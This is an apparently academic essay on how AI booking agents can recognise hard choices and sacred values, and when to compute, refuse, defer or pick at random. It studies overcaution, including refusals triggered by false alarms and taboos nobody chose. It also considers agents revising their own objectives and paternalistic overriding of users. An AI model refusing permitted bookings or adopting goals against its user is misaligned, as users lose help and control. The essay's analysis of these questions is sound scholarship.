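Wang names three kinds of harm that follow when an agent can't identify hard choices. The "blockage problem" is that designers can't align an agent with several values if the agent needs exact weights and no exact weights are correct. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree on everything, including that a particular choice is hard. An agent with exact weights would still disagree, because it would find a best option.

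The precise exchange rate that a designer has to invent for a booking agent does limited damage, because it decides the outcome only when reasonable rates favour different options. If they all favour the train, the agent will choose the train whichever one the designer picked. Wang also concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software with the same defect, but thinks the problem matters more for AI agents because they do a wider range of things with less supervision.

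The "untrustworthiness problem" concerns how an agent looks to the people who rely on it. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang says that if the student had found this easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and that we may feel the same about an agent that never finds anything hard. The hospital experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that people react this way only to some choices. Participants were less outraged when the administrator agonised over which of two boys to save, but more outraged when he agonised over whether to spend money on saving one. An agent that hesitated over every conflict of values could therefore lose trust too.

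The "unreliability problem" is the most serious for a booking agent, because buying an option doesn't show that the buyer thought it was better. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. An agent that learns from bookings may infer a preference the buyer never had. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that developers generally collect preference data for training models by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them say the two are incomparable.

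### A set of weightings that must agree

Wang's remedy builds on Rabinowicz's idea that it can be permissible to prefer either of two options. Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, another philosopher, compare a torn person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang suggests giving an agent several weighted sums, each with its own precise weights. The agent prefers an option only if it scores higher on every sum. If the sums rank the options differently, even by nine to one, the agent marks the choice as hard.

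The mathematics is not new. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes sets of utility functions as the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences, and *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) used the set of all coherent ways to complete someone's preferences to guide choice. Wang's theoretical work uses this set to detect hard choices, but Wang has not built an agent that does so.

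Suppose that every rate from €10 to €30 per uncomfortable hour is acceptable to a user, and that comfort and money are still the only things that matter. The coach takes five hours longer. As the fares change, the lowest and highest rates give these results:

| Coach saves | Saving per extra hour | At €10 an hour | At €30 an hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €8 | Train ahead by €10 | Train ahead by €110 | All favour the train |
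| €90 | €18 | Coach ahead by €40 | Train ahead by €60 | Split |
| €95 | €19 | Coach ahead by €45 | Train ahead by €55 | Split |
| €200 | €40 | Coach ahead by €150 | Coach ahead by €50 | All favour the coach |

The €5 voucher raises the saving from €18 to €19 an hour, but the weightings still give different answers, as they should if the choice is hard. With a single rate of €18, the voucher would have turned a tie into a win for the coach. The agent only has to check the two ends of the range, because the coach's advantage falls steadily as the rate rises. If €10 and €30 give the same answer, so does every rate in between.

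Each further consideration with its own range makes it more likely that the weightings disagree. Without the wait at the empty stop, all the weightings favour the train only if the coach saves less than €50, and favour the coach only if it saves more than €150. If avoiding the wait is worth between €5 and €25, those limits become €55 and €175. An agent that kept a range for every feature of a journey might find nearly every choice hard.

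The method also gives odd results when chance is involved. Suppose a standby ticket gives the user an equal chance of the €45 coach or the €135 train, and the alternative is a bus that costs €95 and takes 2.5 hours longer than the train. On average, standby also adds 2.5 hours but costs €90, so it is €5 better than the bus under every weighting. Yet the bus is better than the coach under some weightings and worse under others, and the same is true of the bus and the train. The agent would therefore buy the standby ticket even though neither journey it might lead to is better than the bus under every weighting.

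*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that this difficulty is general. Under its negative dominance principle, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. Given enough incomplete preferences, this principle conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. A designer has to give up one of the two, or let the agent use the set only where the outcomes are fairly certain.

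### Where the range comes from

A split can mean two different things, and the calculation doesn't show which. Wang distinguishes the set of weightings from robust optimisation, which also uses a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct and unknown. In practice, both methods can use the same numbers. A split over rates of €10 to €30 means that the agent doesn't know enough if these are the rates the user might have, but that the choice is hard if they are the rates the user would accept after careful thought. Whoever sets the range has therefore already partly identified which choices are hard. If the range narrows as the agent learns more about the user, that would be one sign that it reflects the agent's uncertainty rather than a hard choice.

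The obvious source for the range is what the user has done before. Bontempi proposes inferring people's weights from the automated behaviour they accept. Bontempi assumes that this behaviour is the best available by the person's own weighted sum, and works out which weights would make it so. For example, a driver in Naples might accept a self-driving car that its makers trained on quiet roads in Arizona, where collisions are unlikely. On this method, the driver is implicitly giving human life a lower weight than the designers intended.

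The inference fails if the driver never noticed how the car handles crowds, or if accepting and rejecting the car were both reasonable. The Naples driver may have no precise weights for the method to recover.

The same problem arises with tickets. Suppose a user once took a coach that saved €18 for each extra hour of travel, and later took a train when the coach would have saved €22 an hour. No single rate explains both bookings, because the first implies a rate of at most €18 and the second a rate of at least €22. An agent that assumes a single rate must treat one booking as a mistake. An agent that assumes a range can conclude that the range extends down to €18 or lower and up to €22 or higher. But the user may have taken the train because of a painful hip, in which case neither conclusion is right.

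Consistent bookings don't prove that a user has a single rate. A user who takes the coach when it saves €25 an hour, but the train when the coach would save only €12, might have a fixed rate of €20. They might also have a range from €10 to €30, within which they choose by habit. Past choices can show the minimum width of a range, but not where it ends. To find the ends, an agent needs to know which trades the user would always accept and which they would never accept, and few booking histories contain that information.

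An agent can fill some gaps with data from other people's bookings, but this introduces a different error. If half of hip patients have a rate of €10 and the other half €30, the choice at €18 is easy for each of them. An agent that assigned every patient the whole range from €10 to €30 would treat the choice as hard every time.

### Floors and tiny risks

For some users, certain losses should not be weighed against savings. The agent can handle these with a floor, which is a minimum of comfort, dignity or safety that the user won't give up for any saving. The agent first removes every option below the floor and then compares the rest. If the user has ruled out journeys on which strangers would have to help them in the toilet, the agent removes the coach whether it saves €90 or €9,000, and never has to put a price on that help.

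Floors work well for features that a journey either has or lacks. They are harder to apply to safety, because every journey carries some risk. A designer might therefore give safety what philosophers call lexical priority, which means the agent compares journeys by safety first and looks at the price only if they are exactly equally safe.

Suppose the coach causes one more death per billion journeys than the train. If safety has absolute priority over price, the agent has to book the train even if the coach would save a million euros. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, avoiding that extra risk is worth about 1.4 cents. Two journeys almost never carry exactly the same risk, so price would hardly ever matter. No agent can estimate risks that precisely, so errors in its data would often determine which ticket it bought.

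Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with this structure may become irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical whenever it is uncertain whether the higher consideration applies. For example, a safety rule that covers only certain death would never affect an agent's decisions, while an agent that had to prevent any risk of death could never let the user leave the house.

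The usual fix is a probability threshold. The agent might ignore any added risk of death below 1 in a million and refuse any risk above it, however much money it would save. This handles the one-in-a-billion case, but it makes the agent treat nearly equal risks very differently, ignoring an added risk of 0.99 in a million and refusing one of 1.01 in a million.

Small risks also add up. Two coach journeys that each add a risk of 0.6 in a million are each allowed, but together they add 1.2 in a million, which is over the limit. This is Huemer's paradoxical case, in which each of two actions is permissible but the pair is not. An agent could also get round the rule by booking one dangerous journey as two separate tickets.

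A yearly allowance would close that gap. If the user may take on an added risk of 10 in a million each year, the agent can book 16 such coaches but not a 17th. But the 17th coach is no more dangerous than the first, and the agent would refuse it only because the user needed it late in the year. Alternatively, the agent could put a price on risks below the threshold and refuse those above it. Small risks would then count, but the agent's treatment of risk would still change abruptly at the threshold. It would price a risk just below 1 in a million at about $14, and no amount of money would be enough to justify one just above it.

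Another approach sets the threshold by how bad the harm is. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* does this for severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change, using a separate scale for catastrophes that takes priority over ordinary costs. For a traveller, this would stop a bruise from outranking every saving. But death is catastrophic even when its chance is one in a billion, so a threshold for harm doesn't solve the problem of tiny risks by itself.

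All of these repairs have an arbitrary cutoff, but a designer can at least make it visible to the user. "No unstaffed stops after 10 p.m." is a crude substitute for calculating the risk of falling, and it treats 9.55 and 10.05 very differently. But the agent can check it against a timetable, and the user can understand and change it. The agent can then weigh the small remaining risks against money. A floor can also rule out every option the user can afford, as when a user with €100 has ruled out the coach and the train costs €135.

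### Losing money one swap at a time

An agent that uses a set of weightings can still lose money by swapping tickets back and forth. Suppose it holds a refundable €45 coach ticket and could take a €135 train instead, at €18 for each hour saved. Some weightings value an hour at more than €18 and others at less, so the agent may swap the coach for the train. If the same coach then costs €50, switching back saves €17 for each extra hour of travel. The weightings are split at that rate too, so the agent may swap back, leaving the user €5 worse off.

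No single rate would have led to both swaps. The first makes sense only at €18 an hour or more, and the second only at €17 or less. If both fares keep rising by €5, the agent can keep repeating the two swaps, and each step will look as reasonable as the last.

Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses one with the same structure, in which someone swaps A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. He points out that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the victim may turn down the second swap. But ordinary changes in fares can make a booking agent lose money even if nobody is exploiting the user. Gustafsson also constructs a longer sequence in which a cautious agent pays at the first step, because it foresees that refusing could leave it with something even worse. He concludes that having any gaps in one's preferences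 is irrational.

To block such losses, *There are no coherence theorems* proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the €45 coach when it swapped it for the train. The same coach at €50 is worse, so the agent has to keep the train. It loses nothing by doing so, because it didn't prefer the €50 coach to the train.

The essay shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are consistent and the agent knows in advance which offers will come and can plan for them. A booking agent rarely knows which offers will come. If the railway withdraws the booked assistance after the swap and the user is now clearly better off on the €50 coach, the rule still forbids the agent from booking it. A workable version would let the agent break the rule when something unforeseen happens and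 every weighting favours the forbidden option.

Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow the rule when it makes the second choice. The €45 coach is no longer for sale, so it no longer matters that the agent turned it down. The agent should compare only the train and the €50 coach, and neither is better. In his view, the mistake was the first swap, which exposed the user to a loss with no prospect of anything better than the coach they already had.

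This is a serious objection to the rule as a principle of rationality, but it matters less for the design of an agent. The user pays for the whole sequence of choices, and a designer can foresee that circling among options costs money. Keeping the train is also one of the two choices Gustafsson allows at the second step. The rule therefore never requires anything he would call a mistake there, even if he is right that the agent itself has no reason to follow it.

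An agent could instead refuse to swap unless every weighting favours the new ticket. This rule would also prevent the €5 loss, but it can miss savings. Suppose the agent knows that the railway will offer the same coach for €40 to anyone holding a rail ticket. If the agent kept its €45 coach ticket, it would never receive the offer.

Another worry is that the rule could gradually give the agent a complete ranking. After turning down the €45 coach for the train, the agent behaves as if the train were better than the €50 coach, although only some of its weightings rank the train higher. With enough such choices, it might act as if it had a single exact exchange rate.

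*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* addresses this worry with a more formal rule, under which an agent picks an acceptable plan that no other available plan has beaten at an earlier point. The article proves that such an agent avoids sure losses even when it is uncertain what will happen. It compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. The article also shows that unexpected options may lead the agent to fill some gaps in its preferences, but only up to a limit.

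Whether the agent fills a gap hardly matters for a single trip home, but it would matter if one arbitrary choice of the train in March led the agent to reject every slightly more expensive coach for the rest of the year. A designer can prevent this by having the agent forget rejected tickets once the journey is over.

### When every weighting agrees and the user is offended

A set of weightings helps an agent identify choices that are hard to calculate, but not choices that people think nobody should calculate. If the coach saves €200, every rate from €10 to €30 an hour favours it on comfort alone. A designer could add a range for a stranger's help in the toilet, say €5 to €40, and every weighting would still favour the coach, so the agent would treat the choice as easy and book it. A user who thinks their bodily privacy is not for sale would be appalled, even though the agent had used a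 range of prices instead of one.

The set can also agree on the right ticket for an offensive reason. If the coach saves €40, every weighting favours the train, but the user may still resent having their privacy in the sum. Conversely, the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona can split the weightings without upsetting anyone. Difficulty and offence are separate matters, so an agent needs a separate check for each:

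| | Weightings agree | Weightings split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | A larger room for €2 more | Lisbon or Barcelona |
| Possibly a sacred value | A coach that saves €200 but requires strangers' help in the toilet | The same coach when it saves €90 |

Wang's proposal covers only the difference between the columns. A check for the difference between the rows would have to come before any weighing, since some people object to the weighing itself. This check could be based on the kind of value and the relationship involved.

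For the value, the agent would check whether an option involves something people often refuse to accept for money, such as intimate help from strangers, exposure of the body or medical details, or serious danger. It would consider the amount at stake as well as the category, because saying a date of birth aloud at a counter also gives up a little privacy. The user's own words and standing instructions should count for more than any general list, given how differently libertarians and socialists reacted to the same deals in the experiments by Tetlock and colleagues.

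To assess the relationship, the agent would ask who gives something up, who gains, and on what terms those people normally deal with each other. Fiske and Tetlock's four schemes can help identify those terms. Pricing the time a daughter spends driving at her hourly wage would be a mistake even if every weighting then gave the same result. The agent should also notice when one person saves the money and another bears the discomfort, as when a son books a coach for his father.

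Nobody appears to have tested such a check, and it would make two kinds of error. One is missing a taboo, so that the agent treats something the user holds sacred as tradeable. The user is insulted, or never learns what the agent traded away, in which case the designer won't hear about it either. Earlier chatbots often overlooked dignity when a scenario only implied it, so an agent that waits for the user to mention dignity would probably miss many cases.

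In a false alarm, the agent treats an ordinary purchase as sacred. It might refuse to compare legroom with money, or book the €135 train for someone who regards a stranger's help as a nuisance and needed the €90. This wastes money and can also insult the user by implying that they are frail or that their thrift is shameful.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 bookings involve a sacred value, and that the check catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 bookings correctly, miss 2 and raise 49 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, so an agent that refused to calculate after every warning would mostly refuse people whose bookings involved no sacred value.

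## When to act, refuse or hand the decision back

An agent still has to do something about the ticket, even if it suspects that the choice involves trading a sacred value against €90, or finds that different weightings favour different options. Whether it should calculate the trade-off, refuse or hand the decision back depends mostly on why the decision is difficult and what the user has already authorised.

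### Computing

People delegate a booking because they don't want to compare the journeys themselves, and an agent that calculates the trade-off spares them the work. It may also be more consistent than they are. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, cites psychological research showing that people often form preferences only when someone asks for them, and may rank the same things differently depending on whether they choose between them or price them. A user might therefore take the coach on a good day and the train on a bad one. An agent with a fixed range of trade-off rates would treat both days alike, and a designer could inspect and correct that range.

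Some people may also be glad not to have made the decision, such as a daughter who would otherwise have to choose between her father's privacy and his safety. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome situations in which a machine acts and nobody is fully responsible. But the company behind the agent may still be held responsible. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe how a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy.

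An agent that computes the trade-off may act on an exchange rate nobody chose. The user said only "cheaply", the designer may never have specified a rate, and a language model's rate can change when someone translates the prompt. A defender of computing can reply that the user will take one of the journeys anyway, so some trade-off is unavoidable, and that the agent can limit itself to choices on which all reasonable rates agree. This defence works for legroom or an hour's wait, but it fails when the user objects to any rate at all.

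Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, worries instead that if an agent mistakes a hard choice for an easy one, it can deprive people of a chance to decide for themselves what matters to them. He thinks such choices typically arise in life-altering matters, such as whether to become a physician or a philosopher, so this worry will rarely apply to a single coach ticket.

### Refusing

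Many people seem to feel that comparing a sacred value with money damages the value. If they are right, an agent can avoid the damage only by refusing to make the comparison. Refusing also makes the agent predictable. A user who has ruled out journeys that require strangers' help knows that the agent will not book one, however large the discount.

But the user still has to get home, and if the agent declines to book the coach and the train sells out, they may spend the night in a station, which could be less dignified than taking the coach. An agent can refuse one exchange and still help with the trip. It can look for a discount on the train and tell the user that it left out the coach, so that they can book the coach themselves.

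Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar limit among humans. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but has no duty to help. But the adviser refuses on their own judgement, while a booking agent usually refuses because of a value it attributes to the user. If the user doesn't hold that value, the agent is imposing a taboo nobody chose, which is no better than imposing a trade-off the user hasn't accepted. The case for refusing is therefore strongest when the user has set the floor.

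### Deferring

Deferring leaves the decision with the person who will travel on the coach and whose money is at stake. They know things the agent doesn't, such as how much €90 matters to them this month. People also seem to prefer this arrangement for serious decisions, since most participants in an earlier study wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice.

Handing the decision back takes time, though, and fares can rise while the agent waits for an answer. The question may also offend the user, particularly if the agent asks how much money would make up for a stranger's help.

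One answer can serve for many journeys. If a question causes €5 worth of annoyance and the user turns the answer into a standing instruction that settles ten bookings, the annoyance comes to 50 cents per booking. This only works for bookings that are alike. For example, a user who accepts the coach while their hip is healing well has not agreed to take it after another operation.

### Picking at random

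If neither journey is better, an agent could toss a coin. Laitinen and Sahlgren end *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* with this idea, though only as an option worth a closer look. A robot would accept all the options in a hard choice as good enough and pick one. This is quick, and it would at least keep the robot from treating one option as slightly better when it isn't.

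In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts coin tosses when someone lacks information, when options are incomparable, or when a vague concept makes it indeterminate which option is better. Chang reserves the term "hard choices" for options that are on a par, and thinks a coin toss between them is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other. Chang treats outside reasons, such as saving time, separately. An agent might still have a reason to toss a coin between two equally suitable hotels if asking would waste the user's afternoon.

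Wang thinks picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona is entirely appropriate, but that it often seems wrong in a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. The journey home lies somewhere between these cases. A coin toss would give the user with the healing hip a 50% chance of needing strangers' help in the toilet. The agent might also be wrong in thinking the choice is hard, and if the user has a clear preference, the toss will go against it half the time. Random picking is therefore safest when the stakes are low or the user has said "just pick one".

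### Who may resolve a hard choice

In Wang's sense, a person resolves a hard choice by thinking it over and forming a preference they did not have before. Sartre's student does this if he decides to join the Free French after long reflection, because he has changed what he cares about most. A coin toss might also lead him to join, but the choice would still be hard. AI agents have no comparable way to revise their own objectives, which Wang calls the resolution problem. Some systems adjust their goals to a limited extent, but only within frameworks that people designed for their own purposes.

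Chang would let machines make decisions as well as give advice. Banks' software already decides who gets a mortgage, and Chang thinks we should accept that such systems will spread and make them as safe as possible. Chang proposes that a machine should recognise when it faces a hard choice and then, in words quoted by Wang, "halt its processing and await human input".

This rests on Chang's view that people can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of someone who makes Harry the best person to spend their life with by committing to him. Other people drift into a relationship without committing, and for them Harry remains on a par with Tom or Dick. A machine might correctly predict how a person would commit, but Chang argues that if the person never does, the machine's values will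 differ from theirs.

Goodman sets a stricter limit, arguing that AI cannot resolve a choice between options on a par because machine learning has to score each outcome with a single number, and no such score can represent those options. The main example is fairness in hiring software. One definition requires men and women to have the same chance of a positive outcome. Another requires suitable men and suitable women to have the same chance of being recommended. Researchers have shown that several such conditions generally can't all hold at once, and Goodman concludes that people have to commit to one.

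Goodman also thinks that AI should not resolve such choices even if it could. Where a choice requires people to decide what matters to them, he calls delegating it "not only impossible" but "unconscionable". This seems right for a choice between two careers, but much too strong for most travel. Goodman's own examples of small but hard choices include whether to holiday in Italy or Ethiopia, and few people would be outraged if a travel agent picked for a client who asked them to. The claim of impossibility also applies only to resolving hard choices. An agent can still notice a hard choice and mark it as such when its weightings favour different options.

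Laitinen and Sahlgren say that machines lack "normative powers", which are powers to create reasons or duties by deciding something, as people do when they make a promise or sign a contract. A robot can end up doing one thing rather than another, but its choice doesn't give anyone a new reason.

They also doubt that designers can solve this problem. A designer could program an agent always to prefer trains to coaches, but the agent would then no longer recognise any choice between them as hard. New hard choices would also arise, such as one between the train and a better coach. And designers may lack the standing to commit on someone else's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare this to a meeting, whose decisions nobody can make in advance. Someone who rigs a voting machine exercises a different power from the voters' power to decide.

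Users do have the standing to decide, and they could express their commitments through settings. But a user who tells an agent to prefer trains when a coach saves €90 may be torn again when it saves €130. Settings can therefore reduce the number of hard choices but not eliminate them. For the remaining choices, Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine a delivery robot that stops and phones its user, though they concede that such calls limit the use of fully autonomous robots.

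Wang considers whether agents should one day resolve hard choices themselves. An agent that can revise its objectives may adopt ones that conflict with its user's. Limiting it to small revisions would reduce the danger, but it may be hard to decide which revisions are small enough to be safe. Shifting objectives would also make the agent's decisions harder to explain, and humans should perhaps make some trade-offs themselves, however capable machines become.

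On the other side, an agent might need to resolve a hard choice itself when no human is available to ask and a coin toss would be inappropriate. Accountability might be another reason. A coin toss cuts the link between an agent's internal state and its action, so if agents could be accountable at all, they would have to resolve a hard choice themselves to be accountable for the result. Wang admits that this is a big "if" and gives no verdict.

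The case for this kind of autonomy is weak for a booking agent, because the user needs a ticket and it makes little difference whether the agent has come to care about train travel. The agent can help a user with a hard choice without making it for them. Villiger suggests that talking to a language model can prompt people to find their own reasons, or to adopt one from its text if they recognise it as theirs. For example, the agent might mention that the train would let the user travel without asking strangers for anything, and the user might realise that this independence matters to them. Simply obeying the model would not count as committing, but Villiger allows that people who would rather drift can use an AI instead of tossing a coin.

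### When a question is worth its cost

Many choices are difficult only because the agent doesn't know what the user prefers. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to decide whether to ask. The paper's example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar by itself, depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

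The same method works for the journey home. Let p be the probability that the user prefers the train. Suppose that wrongly booking the coach would cost the user the equivalent of €80, and wrongly booking the train €50. The expected losses are then:

- if the agent books the train, (1 − p) × €50;
- if it books the coach, p × €80.

If p is 0.6, the train has an expected loss of €20 and the coach one of €48. If the agent can't ask, it should book the train. Tossing a coin would be worse, with an expected loss of €34. A question that the user answers promptly and correctly removes the €20 loss, so the agent should ask if the interruption, any offence and any rise in the fare while it waits add up to less than €20. If there is only a 50% chance that the user will answer in time, the question is worth €10.

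How sure the agent has to be before it stops asking depends on the cost of the question:

| Cost of asking | Ask if the probability that the user prefers the train is |
|---|---|
| €5 | between about 6% and 90% |
| €20 | between 25% and 60% |
| €31 or more | never worth asking |

The losses already depend on an exchange rate. A user who prefers the train but gets the coach saves €90, so a loss of €80 means that the train's advantages were worth €170 to them. A user who prefers the coach but gets the train pays €90 more, so a loss of only €50 means that the train's advantages were worth €40 to them. An agent therefore can't use the rule to work out how to value privacy, because someone has to supply that value first.

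An agent can work out the most it should expect to waste without putting a price on privacy. If the train is at least as good as the coach in every respect except the fare, wrongly booking it wastes at most €90. At a 40% chance of being wrong, the expected waste is at most €36, however much the user values privacy. But €90 matters more to a user who needs it for medicines, and this calculation doesn't account for that.

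When a sacred value is at stake, even a small chance of violating it can justify asking the user. If the harm of wrongly booking the coach is valued at €5,000 instead of €80, and the inconvenience of a question at €5, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user prefers the train is enough to make asking worthwhile. The agent would then question almost everyone about their privacy, including many people who would find the question insulting.

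The rule also doesn't help in a hard choice. It assumes that the user prefers one of the journeys, so that booking the other would be a mistake. If neither journey is better, neither booking is a mistake, so both losses are zero and an agent following the rule would never ask. Chang would have the agent stop and ask in this case, because the user's commitment could make one journey better. The two approaches don't really conflict, because the value-of-asking rule covers missing information, while Chang's argument is about who should decide once there is nothing more to find out.

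Horvitz also recommends "doing less", but doing it correctly, when a program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. A booking agent could hold a train seat without paying for it, then let the user choose. If it has to buy a ticket, a refundable one makes a wrong guess cheaper. With a €10 cancellation fee, wrongly booking the train would cost about €10 instead of €50, provided the user notices in time and the coach still has a seat.

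### Taboos that rest on a mistake

Suppose the user has told the agent never to book a coach because they believe nobody with a stiff hip can use a coach toilet alone. The operator has since installed accessible toilets, so the reason for the rule no longer applies. The agent should tell the user this and ask whether the rule still stands before booking a coach, because the user may have other reasons they never mentioned.

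It helps to know whether the user cares about the rule itself or only about what it achieves. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cautious saver whose financial adviser gambles their retirement savings and wins. The saver has lost nothing if they care only about money, but has lost something, despite being richer, if they also care about not having their savings put at risk. A user who avoids strangers' help only because they fear being dropped might change their mind when they learn that the helpers are trained. Safety figures won't resolve the objection of someone who doesn't want strangers to handle them, because that objection isn't based on a mistake about the danger.

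Some taboos may rest on a philosophical mistake. A user might say that privacy and money can't be compared, for example, which Chang's arguments suggest is false. An agent can still respect the user's authority and follow an instruction based on this claim, without sharing the belief or flattering the user by agreeing with it. A secretary who orders a kosher meal for their employer doesn't have to be Jewish or think the dietary laws are correct. They only have to accept that the employer decides what to eat.

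Overriding the user for their own good would be paternalism, which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe as interfering with someone's autonomy without their consent in the belief that it will benefit them. They think deference can have limits. For example, doctors don't have to order every test an anxious patient wants, and a self-driving car should not copy an owner who cuts across lanes of traffic. One design they describe follows the user's attitude to risk but blocks unreasonable extremes.

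How much deference people expect also depends on the agent's role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish representatives, who must faithfully act as their clients would, from tools for getting good results. They count personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. A booking agent does a travel agent's work but often takes instructions like a personal assistant. It could sensibly rely on its own information about toilets and timetables, but on the user's view of what is degrading. If following a taboo would put the user in serious danger, the agent can warn them and decline to make the booking, but that does not permit it to book the journey the user rejected.

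### When someone else bears the discomfort

A son who asks an agent to get his father home cheaply can decide how to spend his own money, but he usually has no authority to decide whether strangers may help his father use the toilet, so handing the decision back to the son would not be enough. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that when robots affect other people's lives, those people should perhaps have a say too.

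The agent should ask the son to check with his father, or contact the father itself if it has permission. The father's answer can favour either journey. The son may think his father's privacy should not be traded for money, while the father may be happy to accept some help and dislike his son spending €90 on him. The son can still buy the train ticket, since it is his money, but the agent shouldn't tell the father that the coach would be beneath his dignity.

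The choice also affects the passengers who would have to help. The user's consent to their help does not oblige them to give it. An agent that books the coach is relying on people who have not agreed to help, whereas the railway pays its staff to do so.

If nobody can ask the father, the agent has some reason to be cautious. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma discusses the principle that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Here, that would favour the train.

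### Urgent decisions and users out of reach

Sometimes an agent has no time to ask the user. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous. An agent making a booking usually has more time, but the last train may leave in 20 minutes while the user is still under anaesthetic.

The agent should then prefer whatever the user can undo. Here that is the train, because the railway can refund a ticket and nobody can undo a night at an unstaffed stop. If the train is within the spending limit, the agent can book it and report what it did. If the train costs more than the limit, the agent has no authority to buy the ticket, even if the situation is urgent. It could contact someone the user named for such cases or ask the railway to hold a seat. If the coach is the only journey under the limit, the agent could reasonably book it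 for a user who merely dislikes help from strangers, but not for one who has ruled out such help.

An agent that asks a question also needs a plan in case no answer comes. LookOut waited longer for a reply when the user was more likely to want its help, then withdrew if none came. A booking agent can't always withdraw, because the user may be stranded if it does nothing. It is safer to agree in advance what to do if the user doesn't reply by a certain time. Without that instruction, silence doesn't mean the user consents to the coach.

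### One rule for millions of users

A company that designs an agent makes the same decision for everyone who uses it. This creates what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. It is often unclear whether an agent is deciding on behalf of the individual user or a party that controls many agents, such as a designer or regulator.

Whether a choice is made once or set as a rule for many cases can change which option is reasonable. In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Thoma thinks many people would save the one, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But if someone sets a rule for 100 such cases, always taking the chance saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. At that scale, insisting on the certain rescue seems unreasonably cautious.

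In another example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, though a driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

Suppose a million users are in the hip patient's position, and the coach raises each one's risk of a serious fall by 1 in 1,000. One user may reasonably accept that risk to save €90. A company that books the coach for all of them saves them €90 million in total but can expect about 1,000 serious falls, which it can't excuse as bad luck.

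We still can't tell from the large numbers which rule is right. In Thoma's examples, both options save or lose lives, so it is obvious which total is better. The coaches exchange falls for money, at €90,000 a fall, and knowing that price over a million bookings doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The people who fall are also not the people who benefit most, since nearly everyone else saves €90 and gets home safely.

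Thoma gives arguments for both the user's and the designer's perspective. Where reasonable people disagree, it can be fairer to let each of them choose a setting than to impose one company's view on everybody. But if users choose cautious settings, the overall result may be worse than under a central rule. Thoma also thinks it unfair to hold either users or designers responsible for a choice that only makes sense from the other's perspective.

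For the journey home, the strongest argument is for personal settings, because the same user bears most of the risk and gets all of the saving. But a company still has to choose a default for the many people who never open the settings. If it doesn't know their attitudes, the cautious principle favours the train. That could cost a million users up to €90 million in total, including many who would have been content with the coach, so a cautious default should be easy to change. The company should also take responsibility for the default, since only it could foresee the total.

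### Responses to particular cases

In the cases below, the agent has no instructions beyond those mentioned.

| Case | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two trains offer the same assistance, and one is €12 cheaper | Compute | Only the fare differs |
| The user can't decide between Lisbon and Barcelona and says "just pick one" | Pick at random, then stick to it | Either city is acceptable, and the user has handed over the choice |
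| The agent doesn't know whether the user can reach the coach toilet unaided | Ask about the hip, then compute | Information is missing, and the answer settles the matter |
| The user knows all the facts and is still torn between coach and train | Defer | Only the user can commit to one |
| The user has ruled out strangers' help, and the train is within the spending limit | Refuse the coach and book the train | The user set the floor and authorised the cost |
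| The same user has a limit of €100, and the train costs €135 | Defer | Either booking would break one of the user's rules |
| The user has ruled out coaches because of an outdated belief about their toilets | Correct the belief, then defer | The user may have other reasons for the rule |
| A son wants the cheapest journey for his father, who would need strangers' help | Defer to the father | The son has authority over his money, but not over his father's body |
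| The user is under anaesthetic, and the last train, refundable and within the limit, leaves in 20 minutes | Compute, book the train and report it | The user can cancel the ticket but can't undo a night at an unstaffed stop |

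## How to put the choice to the user

Handing a decision back to the user helps only if they read the question, understand it and aren't insulted by it. An agent asking whether its user would take the €45 coach has to choose when to ask and how to mention the stranger's help in the toilet.

### Before, during or after the booking

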